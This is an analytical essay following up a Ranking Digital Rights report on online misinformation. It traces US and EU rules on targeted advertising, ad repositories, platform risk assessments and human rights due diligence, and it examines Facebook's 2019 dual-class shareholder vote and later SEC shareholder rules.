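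The bill also leaves targeting on by default. U.S. Congress' *SECURE Data Act* gives consumers a right to opt out of targeted advertising and requires consent only for sensitive data. According to MediaPost's *House Republicans Introduce Industry-Friendly Privacy Bill*, the opt-out would not cover common forms of targeting. The reason seems to be the bill's treatment of pseudonymised data, which a company files under a code instead of a name. Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *The SECURE Data Act* says the bill largely exempts this data from the opt-out if nobody can reasonably link it to an identified person. Advertising networks often recognise a phone or browser by such a code, so the exemption would probably help them more than Facebook, whose users log in.

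At a hearing in June, some Republicans had doubts too. Cliff Bentz of Oregon said that he often scrolls past privacy policies and clicks "yes", according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). His remark also applies to the 2020 proposal, which relies on active consent for most targeting but would at least make refusal the default and free of charge. Democrats objected more that the bill would override state privacy laws. The bill also gives individuals no right to sue, a right that Maréchal and colleagues had wanted.

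LegiScan's *SECURE Data Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee. In September, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, told Quinlan that the chance of a comprehensive law before the end of the year was "vanishingly small". A narrower children's bill had better prospects. Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026) reported in June that leading House members had agreed on the bill, which included provisions on privacy and data brokers.

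The states have done more. Twenty-two had privacy laws by June 2026, according to Roll Call. New laws in Oklahoma, Louisiana and Alabama take effect in 2027, and a stricter one in Vermont follows in 2028. Many state laws resemble the SECURE Data Act, with an opt-out and a limit tied to disclosed purposes. Maryland's law, in force since October 2025, comes closest to what the report recommends. It limits collection to what is reasonably necessary for a product or service the consumer requested, and it bans both the sale of sensitive data and targeted advertising to minors. Consumers don't request advertising, so a court could read Maryland's limit as equivalent to the purpose rule. But the law also gives adults a right to opt out of targeted advertising, which suggests that its drafters expected such advertising to continue.

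Like the privacy bills, the Honest Ads Act has not become law, despite support from both parties. The House passed its main provisions in 2019 and 2021 as part of a much larger election bill, which the Senate did not pass. Amy Klobuchar, Lindsey Graham and Mark Warner reintroduced it as a separate bill in February 2023, and ProPublica's *Honest Ads Act* (2023) lists no action after its referral to committee the day it was introduced. Center for American Progress' *Honest Ads Act Would Help Curb Foreign Influence in Elections* welcomed a House version from one Democrat and one Republican. No version covers commercial advertising.

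In its 2022 comment to the FTC, Ranking Digital Rights took a harder position and asked the agency to treat commercial surveillance as an unfair trade practice. Such a rule would in effect have banned targeted advertising without an act of Congress. The FTC did not adopt one.

### European advertising rules

The European Union has enacted part of what the report recommended to Congress. Article 26 of its Digital Services Act forbids platforms to target advertisements by profiling people on sensitive data, such as their religion, health, politics or sexual orientation. The ban applies even if the user consents, which is consistent with the report's view that users should not be able to permit some kinds of targeting. Article 28 bans advertising based on profiling when a platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor. Other profiling of adults remains legal if it complies with the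 GDPR. An interest in pseudoscience is probably not sensitive data, so the Act might have allowed Facebook's category for it.

Article 39 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to keep a public repository of all their advertisements, political or not, for a year after each one last appears. Each entry names the advertiser and who paid for the ad, and gives the main targeting criteria and the number of people reached. Entries don't have to include the price, which the Honest Ads Act would require. The repository is still close to the universal database that Maréchal and colleagues proposed, and the big platforms have continued to sell advertising in Europe under this rule.

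Enforcement has begun, with modest penalties. In 2024 LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers in Europe target people by the LinkedIn groups they belonged to. Civil society organisations had complained that this could reveal sensitive traits, and the Commission had asked LinkedIn for information. In December 2025 the Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly because its repository left out basic facts such as who had paid for an advertisement, and partly for two unrelated breaches. TikTok avoided a fine by making binding commitments to improve its own repository.

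The EU's separate regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025, came closer to the targeting rules that the report proposed. Online political advertisers may target people using only data that they collected from those people, who must have explicitly consented to its use for political advertising. They may not profile people using sensitive data. The regulation also requires labels that identify the sponsor, and it covers many issue advertisements.

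Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU, as Google had already done in Maryland. Google complained that the definition was too broad, and Meta called the requirements unworkable. The withdrawal removed targeted political advertisements, as some critics had hoped, but it also deprived small parties and campaign groups of a cheap way to reach voters. These groups now depend more on unpaid posts, which the platforms rank and no advertising repository records. The episode supports the report's case for covering all advertisements, at least for disclosure.

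### Claims of influence

In its 2023 retrospective, which is mostly about the March report, Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) quoted allies who said its work had contributed to some of these changes. Jesse Lehrich, co-founder of the campaign group Accountable Tech, called that report "formative" for a campaign by more than 50 organisations to ban surveillance advertising. He also gave RDR's work partial credit for the Digital Services Act's bans on targeting children and on using sensitive data. The Commission's original proposal of December 2020 contained neither ban. The European Parliament pressed for them later, amid lobbying by many groups, so RDR's influence would be hard to isolate.

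In 2021, Anna Lenhart was advising on bills in Congress, including Lori Trahan's Social Media DATA Act, which would have required platforms to keep thorough advertising libraries. She told RDR that the March report had supplied examples of problematic advertising that were useful for briefing members, and she brought Maréchal into several meetings while Trahan's office drafted the bill. This is good evidence that RDR contributed to the drafting, though the bill did not become law.

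## Human rights due diligence, disclosure and shareholder power

Maréchal and colleagues wanted Congress to make companies find out whether their own systems were hurting people. They also wanted companies to publish what they learned, and shareholders to have enough power to act on it. Privacy rules would limit the data platforms use for ranking, and a public database would expose their advertisements, but neither would make companies check their systems for harm.

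### Why human rights standards

American constitutional rights mostly restrain the government. The First Amendment stops Congress from censoring a post, and the Fourth limits police searches of private messages, but neither binds Facebook. Users therefore have no constitutional complaint when Facebook deletes their posts or infers their politics to sell advertising. Maréchal and colleagues turned to international human rights standards to fill this gap.

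"Getting to the Source of Infodemics" relies mainly on the 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the US government co-sponsored. Under Principle 11, every company should avoid infringing people's rights and address any harm it is involved in, even where national law demands less. These rights include free expression, so a platform also does harm if it deletes legitimate posts while fighting misinformation. But the United Nations treats this responsibility as separate from legal liability, which it leaves largely to national law. A company can ignore the Principles without breaking any law, so the report recommends that Congress make part of them compulsory.

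Principle 16 covers the company's commitment, and Principle 17 sets out the due diligence that should follow:

1. The company commits itself in a public policy, which its most senior leaders approve and its operating rules reflect.
2. It assesses the harm its business does or could do, and consults the people affected.
3. It acts on the findings, with a budget and someone in charge.
4. It tracks whether the response is working.
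5. It reports enough for outsiders to judge that response.

Human rights due diligence is supposed to be continuous. Facebook would have reviewed its audience categories before offering them to advertisers, removed the "pseudoscience" category, checked whether similar advertisements still reached the same users, and published the result. Instead, Facebook removed the category after a reporter asked about it.

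Under Principle 19, what a company should do depends on its part in the harm. A company that causes or contributes to harm should stop doing so, while one linked to the harm only through a business partner should use whatever influence it has over that partner. A platform that merely hosted a false claim about a cure could argue that the harm was someone else's, but it would be much harder to deny contributing if its software had picked out the people most likely to believe the claim. The report's argument about ranking and targeting therefore also affects how much responsibility the platforms bear.

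### What the companies disclosed

The evidence that the platforms were neglecting this work comes mainly from a pilot study. *RDR Corporate Accountability Index* (Brouillette, Maréchal and colleagues, 2020) compared the published policies of eight companies with 25 indicators on targeted advertising and algorithms. Five were American (Apple, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter) and three were European telecommunications companies (Deutsche Telekom, Telefónica and Vodafone). A second researcher checked each finding, and the companies could comment on it. The team did not score the companies because the indicators were still drafts.

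None of the eight companies disclosed that it assessed the human rights risks of targeted advertising. Three disclosed some assessment of their algorithms. Telefónica's covered free expression, privacy and discrimination, with further evaluation whenever it raised a concern. Microsoft reported that it had begun assessing its artificial intelligence in 2017, and Deutsche Telekom disclosed an assessment of privacy risks only. Only Telefónica disclosed both an assessment and a clear commitment to human rights in this area. Microsoft and Deutsche Telekom had published no clear commitment, while Vodafone had published one but no evidence of an assessment.

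The American platforms look worse than the European telecommunications companies in the study, but the comparison favored the Europeans. RDR included the telecommunications companies partly because its earlier research had found them among the few that assessed their algorithms. They also do not run social networks, so their example shows that a large company can do such assessments, but not how hard they would be for Facebook.

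A more serious limit of both the pilot study and the RDR Index is that published policies do not show what a company actually does. In 2021, former Facebook employee Frances Haugen leaked documents showing that the company's staff had studied how a 2018 change to its news feed rewarded outrage. Although this research was not a human rights assessment, it shows that Facebook knew more than it had published. Disclosure matters because people outside the company could not press Facebook about research they had never seen.

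Facebook had published work from a US civil rights audit, begun in 2018 and led by Laura Murphy, that dealt with discriminatory ad targeting among other things. Maréchal and colleagues describe the audit but say Facebook disclosed no process for assessing how targeted advertising affected human rights. These statements can be consistent if a "process" has to be regular and cover the whole business, but a reader could easily conclude that Facebook had done nothing.

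As members of the Global Network Initiative, Google and Facebook let independent assessors examine how they handled government demands to remove content or hand over user data. The initiative did not cover the companies' own ranking or advertising.

Companies still performed poorly on targeted advertising five years later. Ranking Digital Rights' *The 2025 RDR Index* (2025) evaluated 14 companies, and none earned more than half of the available points in this area. Only Google's parent, Alphabet, disclosed any assessment of the effects of its targeted advertising. This was a civil rights audit that included content moderation on its advertising platforms, and RDR could not tell whether the audit was part of a regular process. Meta and Microsoft had become less open on the subject. Eleven companies disclosed nothing about advertisements they had removed for breaking content rules.

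The results on algorithms were more mixed. Meta explained more than before about how it ranks and recommends content. But Ndiwalana reports in *User data fuels Big Tech's algorithms, and there's no opting out* that fewer than half of the companies assessed the human rights impact of their algorithms, as in 2020 and 2022. Only Samsung explicitly committed to human rights in developing and using algorithms.

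### Algorithms, social impact and revenue

Maréchal and colleagues wanted Congress to require the disclosures that the companies had not made voluntarily. Platforms would have to explain how their content-shaping algorithms work, including what influences the results and how users can change them. They would also have to report on their social impact in a formal and comparable way. Facebook, Google and Twitter already published a good deal about this, but scattered it across policy pages, blog posts and transparency reports.

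An explanation of ranking can be accurate but not very useful. Facebook could truthfully list a user's past reactions as one factor without revealing how much weight they carry or what happens to false posts as a result. To test the report's argument, researchers would need data on the ranking's effects.

The companies would also have to disclose what percentage of their revenue came from targeted advertising. Their published figures gave only totals for all advertising. Maréchal and colleagues thought the percentage would help investors weigh what a company earned from targeting against the harm it risked.

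Companies would need a definition of targeting before they could report their revenue from it. If a person in Chicago searches Google for running shoes and sees an advertisement from a Chicago shop, the search term is context but the location is data about the person. Google would have an obvious reason to call the advertisement contextual. Facebook's revenue from targeted advertising would probably be so close to its total advertising revenue that investors would learn little from the figure. A breakdown by the kind of data used would be more informative. Percentages also don't show how much money is involved. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, brought in more than $7.5 billion from advertising in 2019, a small part of the company's revenue.

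The report relies on investors to use this information, and it overstates how many were likely to. It puts global sustainable investment at "nearly $40 trillion" in 2018, but the headline of the Bloomberg article it cites gives $30.7 trillion, so the report's figure is about 30 per cent too high. Even the lower total included many funds that only avoided certain industries, such as tobacco, and had no particular reason to study Facebook's ranking.

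Investors and human rights advocates also have different concerns. An investor usually wants to know whether a social problem will cost the company money, while Principle 17 requires a company to consider the risks to other people as well as to itself. These concerns overlap when a scandal drives away users or leads to a fine, but not when a harm is profitable and nobody punishes it.

Enthusiasm for sustainable investing has since faded in the US, where investors withdrew more from such funds in 2023 than they put in. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, adopted a rule on climate disclosure in 2024 and stopped defending it in court a year later. The SEC has not required platforms to report their revenue from targeted advertising or their effects on users' rights.

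### Europe's risk assessments

The European Union has required much more. Article 27 of its Digital Services Act requires platforms to state in their terms the main factors behind their recommendations and any options users have to change those factors. Under Article 38, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer at least one option without profiling for each recommendation system. In October 2025, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users keep a feed without profiling once they had chosen it. Meta said it would appeal.

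Articles 34 and 35 turn much of Principle 17 into law for the largest services. At least once a year, these companies must assess the risks their services pose to fundamental rights, elections and public health, among other things, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. They have to consider the influence of their recommendation and advertising systems. Independent auditors check compliance, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover. A wave of false cures in a new pandemic would clearly fall under this duty. (Ndiwalana attributes it to the EU's AI Act, but it comes from the Digital Services Act.)

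By 2026 many platforms had completed three rounds of assessments, which critics found lacking in detail. ECNL (2026), a legal centre that supports civil society groups, found that platforms generally listed their categories of risk and how they judged severity, but did not explain what they had measured or how much risk they considered acceptable. Without a threshold for acceptable risk, a platform can describe almost any risk as under control.

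The Knight-Georgetown Institute gives the example of YouTube's assessment, which considers whether the platform's design could contribute to behavioural addiction in children. The assessment mentions tools that limit screen time but omits the evidence that tracking should provide on whether they help.

EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* notes that the first round of assessments contained too little analysis of how platforms' recommendation algorithms and other design features shape risks. EPD, a network of organisations that support democracy, and the Civil Liberties Union for Europe compared the reports of November 2025 with the earlier set. They found no meaningful progress in how platforms dealt with threats to elections and civic debate. The companies still blamed these threats largely on outsiders. The EU had asked about the systems that Maréchal and colleagues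 call upstream, but the companies mainly described how other people used them.

These critics generally favour tougher regulation, and they worked from public versions of the reports, from which companies may remove confidential material, but their complaints are specific enough for a regulator to check. The regulators' evidence can also be hard to trace. HIIG's *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticises the first EU-wide report on these risks for being detailed about the material that came from platforms but vague about research from academics and civil society.

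The Commission can also investigate a platform directly and demand internal data that outside critics never see. It opened proceedings against TikTok after Romania's constitutional court annulled the 2024 presidential election. According to the digital rights group EFF, the Commission was investigating the risk that people had manipulated TikTok's recommendation system through coordinated or automated activity.

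Europe's general law on due diligence has become much narrower. The EU's justice commissioner, Didier Reynders, promised such a law in April 2020, and Maréchal and colleagues complained that the discussion had ignored the rights of people who use digital platforms. The directive that followed in 2024 covered EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover. Before it applied to any company, the EU raised the thresholds to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion, dropped common rules for suing companies, and postponed compliance until July 2029. Google and Meta still earn enough in Europe to be covered. But lawmakers designed the directive mainly to address labour abuses and environmental damage in supply chains, so it will probably matter less to social media users than the Digital Services Act. The US Congress has not passed a law comparable to either.

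### Facebook's 2019 vote

Even well-informed shareholders can do little if a founder outvotes them. Dual-class shares make this possible by giving some shares more votes than others. Suppose a company has 85 ordinary shares with one vote each and 15 founder's shares with ten votes each. The founder owns 15 per cent of the shares but has 150 of the 235 votes, or 64 per cent. If the founder opposes a proposal and 68 per cent of the ordinary shares support it, it receives about 58 votes, or 25 per cent. If all the ordinary shares supported it, it would still receive only 36 per cent.

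Facebook had this structure in May 2019, when shareholders voted on a proposal to replace Mark Zuckerberg as chairman with an independent director while keeping him as chief executive. Maréchal and colleagues report that 68 per cent of the holders of ordinary Class A shares supported the change, but that it won only 20 per cent of all votes because each Class B share, most of them Zuckerberg's, carried ten votes.

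The company's figures support both percentages, with one correction. Facebook's *Form 8-K* (2019) records 1,139,241,589 votes for the proposal and 4,546,321,706 against, or 20.0 per cent support. The filing does not divide the votes by class, but the Class B shares at the meeting carried 4,009,728,410 votes. If Class B holders cast all of these against the proposal, the remaining 536,593,296 votes against it came from Class A holders, and 68.0 per cent of Class A votes were in favour.

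That is a percentage of the votes cast, not of shareholders. Brokers held about 410 million shares that they did not vote on this proposal, usually because the owners had sent no instructions. When these and the abstentions are counted, 54.5 per cent of the Class A shares at the meeting supported the proposal, which is still a majority but a much smaller one. *Facebook, Inc* (2020), by Trillium Asset Management, the investment firm behind the proposal, also gives 68 per cent, after excluding the shares of 13 executives and directors.

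Another result in the filing fits the report's case less well. A proposal for Facebook to publish a report on its content governance, a subject much closer to misinformation than the choice of chairman, received only 5.7 per cent of the votes. By the same calculation, that was at most 20 per cent of the Class A votes, so ordinary shareholders would have defeated it even without Zuckerberg's votes. In 2019 they mostly wanted a stronger board, but it is unclear whether they would have used one to change how Facebook handled content.

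Shareholders can sometimes influence a company without winning a vote. Open MIC's *As Antitrust Concerns Grow, Facebook Encounters Renewed Pressure from Investors* reports that nearly half of independent shareholders backed a proposal for a risk committee in 2018. Less than a month later, Facebook added risk oversight to the duties of an existing board committee. The change required little of Facebook, but it suggests that management paid attention to the independent vote.

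Twitter does not fit the argument well, because it had no dual-class shares, yet the 2019 RDR Index found that it disclosed less about human rights due diligence than any other American company evaluated. In 2022, Twitter's shareholders approved its sale to Elon Musk at well above the market price. Its human rights team was gone soon afterwards, and Ranking Digital Rights' *2025 RDR Index spotlights stagnation from Big Tech despite seismic shifts* (2025) reports that the company, now called X, fell from first place to seventh. Shareholders who can overrule management may use that power to protect users, but they may also use it only to get the best price.

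Defenders of dual-class shares usually argue that a founder who cannot lose a shareholder vote can accept lower profits to pursue a long-term goal. That goal could be user safety, but nothing obliges the founder to choose it.

### Shareholder rights since 2020

The report asked the SEC to scrap its plan to make shareholder proposals harder to file, but the SEC adopted the plan that September. Under the new rules, an investor who has held shares for only one year needs $25,000 worth to file a proposal, up from $2,000. The SEC also raised the support a proposal needs before shareholders can file it again. After three votes within five years, a company can exclude a proposal if it won less than 25 per cent in the most recent vote, up from 10 per cent.

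This rule counts all votes together, so it makes dual-class shares even more powerful. At Facebook, the proposal for an independent chairman won 68 per cent of outside votes but only 20 per cent of the total. If a third vote had produced the same result, the company could then have kept the proposal off the ballot.

In November 2025, SEC staff announced that until the following autumn they would not review most companies' reasons for excluding shareholder proposals. Companies had previously asked the staff to confirm that they could leave a proposal out. Without that review, a shareholder who objects may have to go to court, which few small investors can afford.

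The US has not phased out dual-class shares either, which Maréchal and colleagues wanted to end within a reasonable period after a company goes public. A federal appeals court ruled in 1990 that the SEC had exceeded its authority when it tried to restrict them through stock exchange rules, so a phase-out would probably need an act of Congress, which the report recommended. Dual-class shares have become more accepted in financial markets. S&P Dow Jones Indices barred new dual-class companies from the S&P 500 in 2017 but lifted the ban in 2023.

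The proposal for an independent chairman at Facebook again won the support of 63 per cent of independent shareholders in 2020, according to PRI, a UN-supported investor network. Meta's shareholders were still voting on a proposal about its dual-class share structure at the 2026 meeting, according to a filing reproduced by Boardroom Alpha. Such a proposal cannot pass unless Zuckerberg agrees.
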